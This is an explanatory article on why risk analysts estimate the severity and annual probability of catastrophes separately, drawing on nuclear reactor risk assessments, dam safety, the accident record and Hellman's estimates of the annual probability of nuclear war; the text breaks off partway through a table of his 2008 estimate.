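# Estimating the severity and the annual probability of a catastrophe separately

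## Why are severity and annual probability kept apart?

The risk of a rare disaster depends on how likely it is in a given year and how much harm it would do. Analysts of reactors and dams usually estimate these separately and combine them late, if at all. The practice took shape in British and American reactor safety work between the 1950s and the 1970s and has since spread. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines the risk from advanced AI systems as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and takes examples of how to limit it from aviation and nuclear power.

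The failure event is the precisely defined event whose annual probability someone wants to know, such as damage to a reactor core, the breach of a dam or the start of a nuclear war. The failure rate, written λ and also called the hazard rate, is the expected number of failure events per year. The annual failure probability is the chance that at least one happens within a year. Severity is the amount of harm done if the failure event happens, measured for example in deaths, money or hectares of contaminated land.

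The definition of the failure event determines how much of the uncertainty is in the severity and how much is in the probability. The radiation specialists Beninson and Lindell note in their conference paper *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that "event" can mean either an initiating incident or one particular final consequence. If the event is a burst pipe, the harm may range from nothing to a large release, so the severity is a range of values. If the event is a release of a stated size, the definition fixes the severity, and the uncertainty is in the probability instead. Either definition can work, but an estimate based on one can't be compared with an estimate based on the other.

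### Kaplan and Garrick's definition

The usual reference for the split is *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), in which Kaplan and Garrick argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the complete table, the set of triplets (s, p, x).

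"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and prefers "probability and consequence". With a single scenario, multiplying makes a rare catastrophe equal to a frequent nuisance whenever their products match. With many scenarios, it gives the average damage, from which the probability and consequence of each scenario can't be recovered.

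Critics of early reactor studies objected that the table of scenarios could never be complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row for everything nobody had thought of. They pointed out that there is always some evidence about this row, since any scenario that had already occurred would have its own row, so none of the unlisted ones has happened in all the years of operation. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can then be applied to the extra row like any other. This answers half of the complaint. The row also needs a damage figure, and years without a surprise help estimate only how often surprises happen, not how bad one would be.

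They also distinguished frequency from probability. In their usage, a frequency is how often an event would occur if one could run the plant for millions of years and count, while a probability is a degree of belief. Since nobody has run the plant for that long, the analyst is unsure of the frequency and assigns probabilities to its possible values. He might be 90% confident, for instance, that it is below one in 10,000 per year.

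### From a rate to a probability

Suppose that the failure rate is constant and that a quiet month makes the next month neither safer nor more dangerous. Cut a period of t years into n equal slices. The chance of a failure event in one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−λt). The chance of at least one failure event is the remainder:

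P = 1 − exp(−λt)

At a rate of 1% a year over 85 years, λt is 0.85 and exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, so P is about 57%. Hellman uses this example in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on nuclear deterrence. If deterrence failed at that rate, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime. Multiplying 1% by 85 gives 0.85, which is the expected number of wars, not the probability of at least one. Over 150 years, the same multiplication would give 150%, which is impossible for a probability.

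Solving the formula for the rate gives λ = −ln(1 − P)/t. A 10% chance over five years gives a rate of 0.105 divided by 5, or about 2.1% a year, slightly more than the 2% you get by dividing 10% by five. When the rate is low, it nearly equals the annual probability. A rate of 0.01 per year, for example, corresponds to an annual probability of 0.995%. The difference grows as events become more common. At one expected event per year, the annual probability is 63%, and it stays below 100% however high the rate is.

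A probability means nothing without a time period. If "a 10% chance of nuclear war" refers to a year, the chance over five years is 41%. If it refers to a century, the yearly chance is about 0.1%, a hundred times lower than in the first reading. Hellman therefore refuses to write "the probability of a nuclear war" and speaks only of its annualized probability.

The unit of exposure matters as much as the unit of time. Koessler and colleagues list a limit for American aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight-hours, and a limit for British nuclear sites that is set per plant-year. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year at exactly the aviation limit would still have one such failure every ten years on average. The same issue arose in the American reactor programme in the 1960s. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a contractor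 estimated no more than one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation. Across the fleet of 1,000 reactors that planners had in mind, that rate allowed two major accidents a year, though it may sound tolerable for a single reactor.

The formula assumes a constant rate, which is sometimes a poor assumption. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk of nuclear war in 66 years, although it made up 0.13% of the time. If the rate varies, the λt in the formula becomes the rate added up over the whole period, so a correct average rate still gives the right answer for 85 years, but it may be far off for the coming month. Hellman keeps the constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come.

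### What the product hides

Multiplying each scenario's failure rate by its mean severity and adding up the results gives the expected annual loss. Its unit is harm per year; TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the example of euros per year.

A hazard that kills one person every year has the same expected annual loss, one death, as a hazard with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Over a century, the first kills a hundred people. The second has only about a one-in-10,000 chance of striking in that time, but would kill a million people if it did. A bad estimate is also harder to detect for the second hazard. Ten years of death certificates would expose a bad estimate of the first, whereas a century without the second is almost certain if its annual probability is one in a million and still 90% likely if it is one in a thousand.

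Beninson and Lindell took an accident from a German reactor study that would give the population a collective radiation dose of 420 million man-rem (the average dose in rem times the number of people exposed), with a probability of 2 in 100 billion per reactor-year. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 0.008 man-rem, a trivial dose. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically lie from their average, is 1,900 man-rem, some 220,000 times the expected value. They concluded that at such probabilities the expected value is no basis for comparison, even if the probability itself were known exactly.

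The example is extreme. In the discussion printed with the paper, another participant observed that the frequency was for a single combination of release, weather, wind direction and site, whereas the German study added up all the combinations. The total probability of a harmful accident is therefore higher, which makes the mismatch smaller but does not remove it. For a single rare event, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 1/√P, so even at a probability of one in 10,000 the standard deviation is a hundred times the mean.

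Beninson and Lindell say that the objection is weak at high probabilities. The expected number of road accidents, for example, is close to the number that will happen, so a health authority can use it to plan how many hospital beds it needs.

Multiplying severity by probability also implicitly decides how much worse a large disaster is than many small ones. It counts a million deaths at once as exactly a million times as bad as one death. Beninson and Lindell report that most writers would give large consequences extra weight at very low probabilities, for example by using P·Q^γ, where Q is the consequence and γ is greater than 1. With γ at 1.2, the second hazard above comes out about sixteen times as bad as the first. Which exponent to use, if any, is a question of values, and readers need both numbers to apply their own choice because the product alone assumes γ = 1.

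Severity and probability can still be multiplied to rank options, such as two designs. Kaplan and Garrick show how to reduce their table to a single figure, but they warn how much information this loses and object to doing it at the start. According to Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, analysts now assess the outcomes of scenarios independently of their probabilities and combine the two only when somebody has to make a decision, because that is when the decision maker's attitude to risk matters. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a manual for American dam safety, defines risk as a product, but the agency's analysts separately estimate the load on the dam, the chance of failure under that load and the consequences. The agency then considers annualized failure probability alongside annualized life loss, and has guidelines for both.

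### The exceedance curve

If one number is too few, a table of hundreds of scenarios is too many to take in. The usual compromise is the exceedance curve, which gives, for each level of harm, the yearly frequency of events at least that bad. Kaplan and Garrick build it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the frequencies from the worst one upwards. An imaginary plant with three accident scenarios shows the procedure:

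| Deaths in the scenario | Frequency of the scenario, per year | Frequency of at least that many deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.01101 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |

Plotting the last column with deaths on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis gives three points that fall from left to right. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, because the frequencies of rare disasters would otherwise be too small to read. Engineers call this graph an F-N curve. Its left end shows how often anything harmful happens, and its right end, if it has one, shows the worst that can happen.

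Beninson and Lindell prove that the area under the curve, plotted on ordinary rather than logarithmic scales, equals the expected annual loss. Here the area is 0.3 deaths a year, and each of the three scenarios contributes 0.1. A plant with only the first scenario, at three times the frequency, would have the same expected annual loss but no disaster worse than ten deaths. The curves of two designs may also cross, in which case one design is safer against small accidents, the other is safer against large ones, and neither risk is simply bigger.

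The curve comes from a 1967 proposal by F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert. Regulators then judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a fixed list of accidents. According to Wellock, Farmer found the list arbitrary. He wanted to consider a range of accidents, each with its probability and consequence, and drew a line on a graph of accident frequency against the release of radioactive iodine-131. Accidents above the line were unacceptable. He believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made the line stricter for large accidents.

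It was less clear whether Farmer's line limited the frequency of each accident separately or the combined frequency of all accidents at least that large. The difference matters because a plant can keep each accident below the line while their combined frequency is too high. Beninson and Lindell thought that only the second, cumulative reading made sense for a whole plant, and that under that reading the slope Farmer had chosen had no obvious justification. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986), in *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk*, disagreed and read the line as a probability density, the probability per unit of release. The area under the line is then proportional to probability, while the area under a cumulative, or exceedance, curve is generally proportional to expected loss. The cumulative form was already familiar from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975,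 which plotted the yearly frequency of air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters against their death tolls.

### Practical reasons for the split

Severity and annual probability are also kept apart because estimating them takes different expertise. The chance that a reactor core is damaged depends on pumps, valves and pipes, and engineers can estimate it from failure records and test results. As Paté-Cornell describes, the harm depends on how much material escapes, where the wind carries it and how many people live there, so estimating it takes meteorologists and radiation doctors. Reactor studies later turned this division of labour into formal stages.

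Severity and annual probability also call for different remedies. The owner of a dam can lower the chance of a breach by strengthening the structure, and can lower the death toll with a tested emergency plan. The two quantities also change for different reasons. The Bureau of Reclamation manual notes that a dam may deteriorate, which raises the probability of failure, and that people may build in the valley below, which raises the consequences. Either change raises the expected annual loss, so an owner who tracked only that figure could not tell whether to strengthen the dam or improve the emergency plan.

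Analysts need to separate severity from annual probability within each scenario, because the cause of a failure can affect its severity. An earthquake that breaks a dam may also block the roads out of the valley, so they need to estimate the death toll for that scenario with the roads blocked. Multiplying the frequency of such earthquakes by the average toll over all breaches would underestimate the expected deaths per year.

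Finally, it may be possible to estimate one quantity but not the other. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for the American Atomic Energy Commission that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The commission polled experts on the probability, and they suggested about one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that nobody knew the figure or ever would. When it tried again in the 1960s, the contractor's estimate was one in 500 years, while another ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion per reactor-year. Even with the death toll held at 3,400, the expected loss would have ranged from about seven deaths per reactor-year to less than a trillionth of one. The commission's staff judged the probability estimates useless, while the consequence figures, Wellock reports, became popular with opponents of nuclear power.

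Hellman estimates an annual probability of nuclear war but does not calculate a death toll. He reasons that a full-scale war would be so catastrophic that only a very small probability could be acceptable.

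## How does a nuclear power plant study separate the two?

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear power plant with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the steps leading to it. A complete PRA has three levels. Level 1 gives the core damage frequency, the average number of times per year that the reactor's fuel overheats so badly that its radioactive contents could endanger the public if they escaped. Level 2 gives how often radioactive material escapes from the plant, how much escapes, and when. Level 3 gives the harm: deaths soon after exposure, cancers years later, and the cost of evacuating people and cleaning or abandoning land.

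*Level 3 PRA Project*, an overview by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the levels as a chain in which the output of each is a conditional input to the next. Level 2 assumes the core is already damaged, and Level 3 assumes radioactive material has already been released. Level 1 therefore covers most of the work on annual probability, while Level 3 covers severity. Level 2 contributes to both, since it estimates how often a damaged core leads to a release and how much material gets out.

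### Event trees and fault trees

A Level 1 analysis starts from initiating events, which are disturbances such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of power from the grid. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which forks at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends either in a safe shutdown or in core damage. Analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the branch probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that sequence. They then add the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency.

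Every fork needs a probability, but whole safety systems usually fail too rarely for analysts to estimate it by counting failures. Analysts instead use a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of its parts. In an invented cooling system, two pumps draw water through one valve, and the system fails if the valve sticks or both pumps fail. If each pump has a 0.02 probability of failing when needed, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the valve has a 0.0006 probability of sticking, the probability that the system fails is about 0.001. Engineers use the term "cut set" for a combination of failures that is just enough to disable the system. The cut sets here are the valve alone and the two pumps together.

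The cooling system is then one step in an event tree. Suppose the plant loses grid power once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. The cooling system then fails with a probability of 0.001. If it does, a cruder backup system takes over, which fails with a probability of 0.1. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Only the first number is per year, because the other two are probabilities that apply once the earlier steps have happened.

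Level 2 extends the tree to the containment, the thick steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Analysts rely more on physics than on failure records at this level, because they have to work out whether steam, burning hydrogen or molten fuel would break the shell. If the containment fails in one case out of ten, the frequency of a large release is 1 in a million per year.

| What happens after the loss of grid power | Frequency per year |
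|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.0999 |
| Cooling fails, backup works | 0.00009 |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.000009 |
| Both fail, containment fails | 0.000001 |

Level 3 assigns a severity to the last row. Suppose the release kills 5,000 people if the wind is blowing towards a city, which happens one day in ten, and 200 people otherwise. The mean severity is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 200 = 680 deaths. Multiplying this by the sequence's annual probability of 1 in a million gives an expected annual loss of 0.00068 deaths.

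A real PRA contains thousands of sequences. Its inputs are easier to check than its results, because pumps and valves fail often enough to leave a record. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), a guide by Siu, Stutzke and other NRC staff, reports that operating statistics for components were generally consistent with the values in PRAs. The same was true for four of the five types of safety system that NRC researchers compared, and the fifth had too little operating data. This agreement does not prove that analysts have combined the parts correctly, or that the tree includes every important path.

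### How much harm follows core damage?

The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011) all involved core damage. Siu and colleagues list the iodine-131 released in each, measured in terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), as 0.55 for Three Mile Island, 130,000 for Fukushima and 1.2 million for Chernobyl. The largest release was about two million times the smallest, so a core damage frequency on its own gives very little information about how much harm an accident would do.

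Regulators partly address this problem by adding a second failure event, the large early release. In American usage, this is a rapid release of radioactive material that begins before emergency measures such as evacuation have taken effect, so people nearby could immediately receive dangerous doses. The large early release frequency is the expected number of these releases per year. Whether a release qualifies depends on timing as much as quantity. At Fukushima, evacuation began about 6 hours into the accident, and the first reactor began leaking at about 15 hours. Siu and colleagues therefore treat Chernobyl as the world's only large early release, even though Fukushima released more than 100 times the amount of caesium-137 that Finland and Canada use to define a "large" release.

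This means that the three levels do not fully separate probability from severity. If a nearby town can evacuate faster, fewer releases count as large early releases, even though the reactor is the same. The frequency therefore already depends on a judgement about emergency planning, which would otherwise belong to Level 3.

Many studies stop before Level 3. NRC staff concluded from a set of full studies in 1990 that core damage frequency could stand in for the risk of later cancers, and large early release frequency for the risk of prompt deaths. The American safety goals address these two risks. The substitution saves a lot of work, but it is only as reliable as the link between release and harm in the older studies, which depends on where people live and how quickly they can leave.

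### From WASH-1400 to the newest study

The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the NRC published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. His team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent a future fleet of 100 reactors. They estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 years for the fleet. The worst accident they considered would cause about 3,300 early deaths, close to the 3,400 that Brookhaven had calculated in 1957. The new study also estimated that accident's frequency, at about one in a billion per reactor-year.

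Some of the study's most useful results were about which accidents contributed most to the risk. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, which plants had to be able to survive. Rasmussen's team found that a small pipe break could contribute more, and that human error and equipment outside the official list of safety systems were also important. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and became serious when a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

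Reviewers had less confidence in the absolute numbers. WASH-1400 estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction and its consequences by a factor of four. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated the error ranges. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Given the group's criticism, a reader of WASH-1400 could not rule out a core melt probability much higher than 1 in 20,000, though the review did not show that the true figure was higher.

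The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150 (1990), covered five plants and made uncertainty a main part of the analysis. Expert panels gave ranges for questions that could not be settled with data, such as how a containment would behave during a meltdown. For accidents that began with faults inside the plant, the mean core damage frequency ranged from about 4 in a million per reactor-year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 3 in 10,000 at Zion in Illinois, so a single figure for "a nuclear reactor" would have hidden large differences between plants.

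In most of the full studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues compare, including NUREG-1150, the top of the 90% range for core damage frequency is roughly ten or more times the bottom. When the range is wide, the choice of which single number to report also matters. In their example, a plant's frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If the uncertainty has the usual lopsided (lognormal) shape, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times as high because the values at the upper end raise it. NRC guidance uses the mean.

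Even these ranges are too narrow. Siu and colleagues explain that the ranges typically cover uncertainty about the inputs, such as a pump's failure rate, but not about whether the model itself is right. They also leave out accident sequences that nobody thought to include. So NUREG-1150 addressed only part of the Lewis group's objection.

The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), which the NRC published in 2012, estimated severity. SOARCA again examined Surry and Peach Bottom, and selected accident sequences with a frequency of at least about 1 in a million per reactor-year, or 1 in 10 million for those in which radioactive material bypasses the containment. It then modelled each accident in detail as if it had happened. In these calculations, radioactive material escaped later and in smaller amounts than in older studies, which left time for evacuation, and almost nobody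 died from acute radiation. The results are good evidence about the selected accidents, but the frequency cut-off excluded rarer sequences, some of which could be worse.

In May 2026 the NRC issued *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)*, the summary of its first full Level 3 study since NUREG-1150. The study covers one site with two pressurized water reactors, and includes accidents during shutdown and accidents involving the spent fuel stored there. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had complained that plant risk studies considered only the reactor core, not the spent fuel in storage pools. The group had also objected that the NRC set no minimum standards for the calculations it required from plant owners.

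For one reactor running at power, the new study gives a core damage frequency of 1.25 in 10,000 per year of operation, or about 1 in 8,000. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, explain that this figure describes the plant as it was in 2012. It leaves out FLEX, the portable pumps, generators and procedures that American plants adopted after Fukushima. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, believes that FLEX has cut core damage frequency by about half. In the institute's response to the summary, *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, Anderson (2026) also writes that the results support SOARCA and show large safety margins. She opposes requiring existing plants to produce full Level 3 studies, which she thinks would cost more than they are worth.

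### Common-cause failure

The calculation for the two pumps multiplied 0.02 by 0.02, which is correct only if the failure of one pump doesn't change the probability that the other fails. But two pumps of the same model may share a manufacturing defect, or the same mechanic may have serviced both badly. Such a failure of several components from a single cause is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both pumps. The chance of losing both then rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0023, most of it from the shared cause. This almost triples both the probability that the cooling system fails and the frequency of core damage in the example. A third pump of the same model would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too.

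Fukushima Daiichi had several layers of protection against a loss of power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded generators, electrical switchgear and the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Units 1, 2 and 3 all suffered core damage, the first within about four hours.

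If four generators each have a 2% chance of failure and fail independently, all four will fail about once in six million attempts. But a flood that covers all four would disable them together, however reliable each one is, so the analyst needs to estimate how often such a flood occurs. If a flood with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year disabled both the main cooling and the backup in the invented plant, it would cause core damage at that same frequency, ten times that of the original sequence.

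The cause of a reactor accident can also make it more severe, as with the earthquake that breaks a dam and blocks the roads out of the valley. For such a reactor accident, the 0.1 probability of containment failure and the estimate of 680 deaths would both be too low, so analysts have to account for the cause at all three levels.

Most PRAs have treated each reactor on a site separately, so Fukushima's three damaged cores fell outside their usual scope. The new NRC study also considers the reactors at its site together. Cooper and Kuritzky report that both would suffer core damage together at a frequency of 1.3 in 100,000 per year, about a tenth of the figure for a single reactor. If the two were independent, the joint figure would be the single-reactor figure squared, or about 1.6 in 100 million, some 800 times lower than the study's estimate.

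Earthquakes account for 53% of the two-reactor frequency, the loss of cooling water systems for 25% and the loss of grid power for 14%, with wind and fire making up the rest. In the strongest earthquakes, both reactors always fail together in the calculation. That result is partly an assumption. Too few common-cause failures across reactors have occurred to measure their rate, so the NRC team assigned generic factors, such as a 20% chance that a common-cause failure at one reactor extends to the other. They chose the factors to err on the high side. The figure of one tenth could therefore be wrong, but not by enough to justify assuming that the reactors fail independently.

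The severity of a double accident is less well studied. Because of the computing involved, the team carried only weather-related losses of grid power and one large earthquake through Levels 2 and 3 for both reactors. The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 8)* (2025) reports that the results for these two initiating events were small compared with those for a single reactor.

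### What does the accident record show?

After Fukushima, several researchers estimated the frequency of core damage without trees, by dividing the number of accidents by the number of years the world's reactors had operated. Siu and colleagues collected these estimates, which differ considerably depending on what the researchers counted.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
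|---|---|---|
| Damaged cores at all power reactors, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 6 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Only reactors in accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Damaged cores at boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1 in 630 |

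The right count depends on what is being estimated. Fukushima should count three times in an estimate of how often a core is damaged, but only once in an estimate of how often a site has a major accident, because its three damaged reactors are not independent pieces of evidence. The accidents in the third row are selected by severity, which leaves out Three Mile Island, so that count estimates the frequency of very large releases rather than of core damage.

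PRAs give lower figures. Siu and colleagues found operators' estimates, mostly from 2008 or later, for 61 American reactors that included fires, earthquakes and other hazards. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The figure in the second row of the table is about eight times that median. Siu and colleagues put the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the American fleet at about 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years if nothing changes. WASH-1400 gave the same fleet figure forty years earlier, but Siu and colleagues regard the match as largely a coincidence because WASH-1400 had not quantified the contribution of earthquakes and fires.

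Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If every reactor in the world had matched the American median, the 15,400 reactor-years behind the second row would have produced 0.77 damaged cores on average. Even with Fukushima counted as one accident, there were four, and the probability of four or more at that rate is under 1%. Either the PRA figures are too low, or the world's reactors have on average been more dangerous than American reactors are now.

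Siu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that pooling the record treats all plants as interchangeable, although a reactor's risk depends on its design, site and operation. Chernobyl's reactor had no Western-style containment, and Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Even among American boiling water reactors, the highest estimate of core damage frequency is about twenty times the lowest. Plants have also changed over time. Studies from the mid-1990s implied about one core damage accident in 100 years for a fleet of 100 American reactors, twice the later estimate, though some of the drop came from better models rather than safer plants.

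The objection rightly rules out using the world average as the risk of any particular reactor. But an industry can say after every accident that the plant was unusual and that everyone else has since fixed the problem. If analysts may discount each accident in this way, no record could ever count against their estimates. Another reason for caution is that earlier risk totals left out important groups of accident sequences. WASH-1400 gave only cursory treatment to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Analysts began to take accidents during shutdown seriously after a French study found that they could be about as frequent as accidents at full power.

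Restricting the count to American light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type, removes much of the mixture but leaves very little data. These reactors had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the median PRA figure, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 17%, so a single accident does not refute the figure, although it fits a rate several times higher even better. From this record, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, which includes most of the operators' estimates.

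They consider PRA the better basis for regulating a particular plant, but think a large gap between its results and the worldwide record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. The new NRC study adds a reason to do so. Its estimate for a single reactor, before FLEX, is 1 in 8,000, which is slightly above the highest of the 61 operators' estimates.

The record of large early releases is even thinner. Chernobyl is the only case in about 15,200 reactor-years worldwide, and American reactors have had none. Using only the American record, Siu and colleagues get a 90% range of 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a 50,000-fold spread. They warn that the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions because there are no events to count.

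## How can an annual probability be estimated for an event that has never happened?

No two nuclear-armed countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can estimate its annual probability by counting past cases. Reactor engineers have a similar problem with large releases, but they can build their estimates from the recorded failures of parts such as pumps and valves. Analysts of nuclear war have to use the number of years without one, the history of crises and false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war, and judgement for what that evidence doesn't cover.

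### What does a run of clean years show?

Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and counts 66 years without a nuclear war. If the annual probability is p, the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, uses this calculation to reject a figure of 10% a year, since the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate would be less than 1 in 500. (The NRC in the title is the National Research Council, not the nuclear regulator.)

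The same calculation gives an upper bound on the annual probability p. Statisticians usually choose the p at which n years without the event would have only a 5% chance, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 66 years without the event, it gives 3/66, or about 4.5% a year, and the exact solution is 4.4%.

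| Annual probability of war | Chance of 66 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 4.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The bound means that if the true annual probability were above 4.5%, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below 4.5%. The record also gives no lower bound. It is less than twice as likely under an annual probability of 0.01% as under one of 1%, although the two differ by a factor of a hundred. An upper bound of 1% would require 300 years without the event, and a bound of 0.1% would require 3,000.

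To get a single estimate instead of a bound, an analyst has to assume something about p before looking at the record. If every value from 0 to 100% was initially equally plausible, the average estimate after n years without the event is 1/(n + 2), or about 1.5% for 66 years. Someone who initially thought 0.01% as plausible as 1% would get a much lower estimate. The starting assumption has a large effect on the answer, as it does for large early releases.

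Another objection is that a nuclear war might have left nobody to do the statistics. If a thousand planets like Earth each had a 10% annual probability of a war that kills everyone, about one would survive 66 years, and its inhabitants would look back on a record with no such war. If the probability were 0.1%, about 936 planets would survive, with the same record. On this view, survivors learn nothing from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. The usual reply is that being alive to ask the question is more likely if the probability is low. Philosophers disagree about whether that reply is legitimate.

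The objection matters less for nuclear war, because a war would probably leave many people alive. Hellman thinks a full-scale war would be likely to kill over a billion people, out of a world population of about eight billion. Suppose a far worse war killed nine people in ten, and suppose we count the people on all the imaginary planets. If the annual probability of war were 10%, only about 1% of the people alive after 66 years would be on planets that had never had such a war. The upper bound on the annual probability rises from 4.4% to a little under 8%, and it would disappear only if a war left almost no one alive.

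### Precursors and the Concorde

The calculation above treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same as a quiet year, because the catastrophe happened in neither. This ignores most of what historians know. Engineers recover some of this information by studying precursors, events that completed some of the steps to a catastrophe and then stopped.

Hellman illustrates the method with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatalities until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. Because the Concorde had made so few flights, that single crash gave it the worst fatal accident rate of any airliner, although the aircraft was no more dangerous than it had been the day before.

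The Concorde crash happened in four steps. A tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought down the aircraft. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one in ten of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. For the last two steps, an analyst could have used data from subsonic airliners and supersonic military aircraft, then adjusted for differences in airflow and sources of ignition.

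In an example with invented numbers, a tyre bursts once in 1,000 flights, one burst in ten pierces a fuel tank, one leak in ten catches fire and one fire in two causes a crash. Multiplying these rates gives about one crash in 200,000 flights. An analyst can calculate this before the first crash, using inputs that mostly come from events that have already happened.

Hellman believes that such a study might well have led to the grounding of the Concorde, though hindsight makes this look easier than it was. The aircraft had also lost parts of its rudders in flight, and a 1998 review of the engines listed 55 "significant risks". An analyst in 1999 would have had reason to worry about these as well as the tyres, without knowing which would cause the first crash. The estimate doesn't require that knowledge, because the frequencies of the different chains of events can be added together.

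Precursors of nuclear war are harder to use because crises vary in severity, while a pump either works or fails. Historians may disagree about which of two crises was more dangerous. The substitutes for data on the later steps are also poor. Hellman suggests using war games and the failures of deterrence before nuclear weapons, such as the outbreak of the First World War. He also makes a rough calculation from an incident in 1999, when an American general ordered a British general under his command to take action at Pristina airport in Kosovo that might have led to combat with Russian troops. The British general refused. Since one of the two officers was willing to take the risk, Hellman suggests 50% as a first estimate of the chance that the other would have been. But the officer who gave the order was bound to favour it, so the sample contains only one decision, the refusal.

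### Hellman's estimate of 2008

Hellman first applied this approach to nuclear war in 2008, looking only at crises involving Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his Stanford University course, explains the calculation step by step.

He found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started such a crisis. The United States placed missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan threatened to reimpose a naval blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and the United States later planned a missile defence system in eastern Europe, which might have led Russia to respond in Cuba. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6% a year. Of the three, only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis.

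| Step | Estimate | Result so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurs that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 in 50 years | 6% |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

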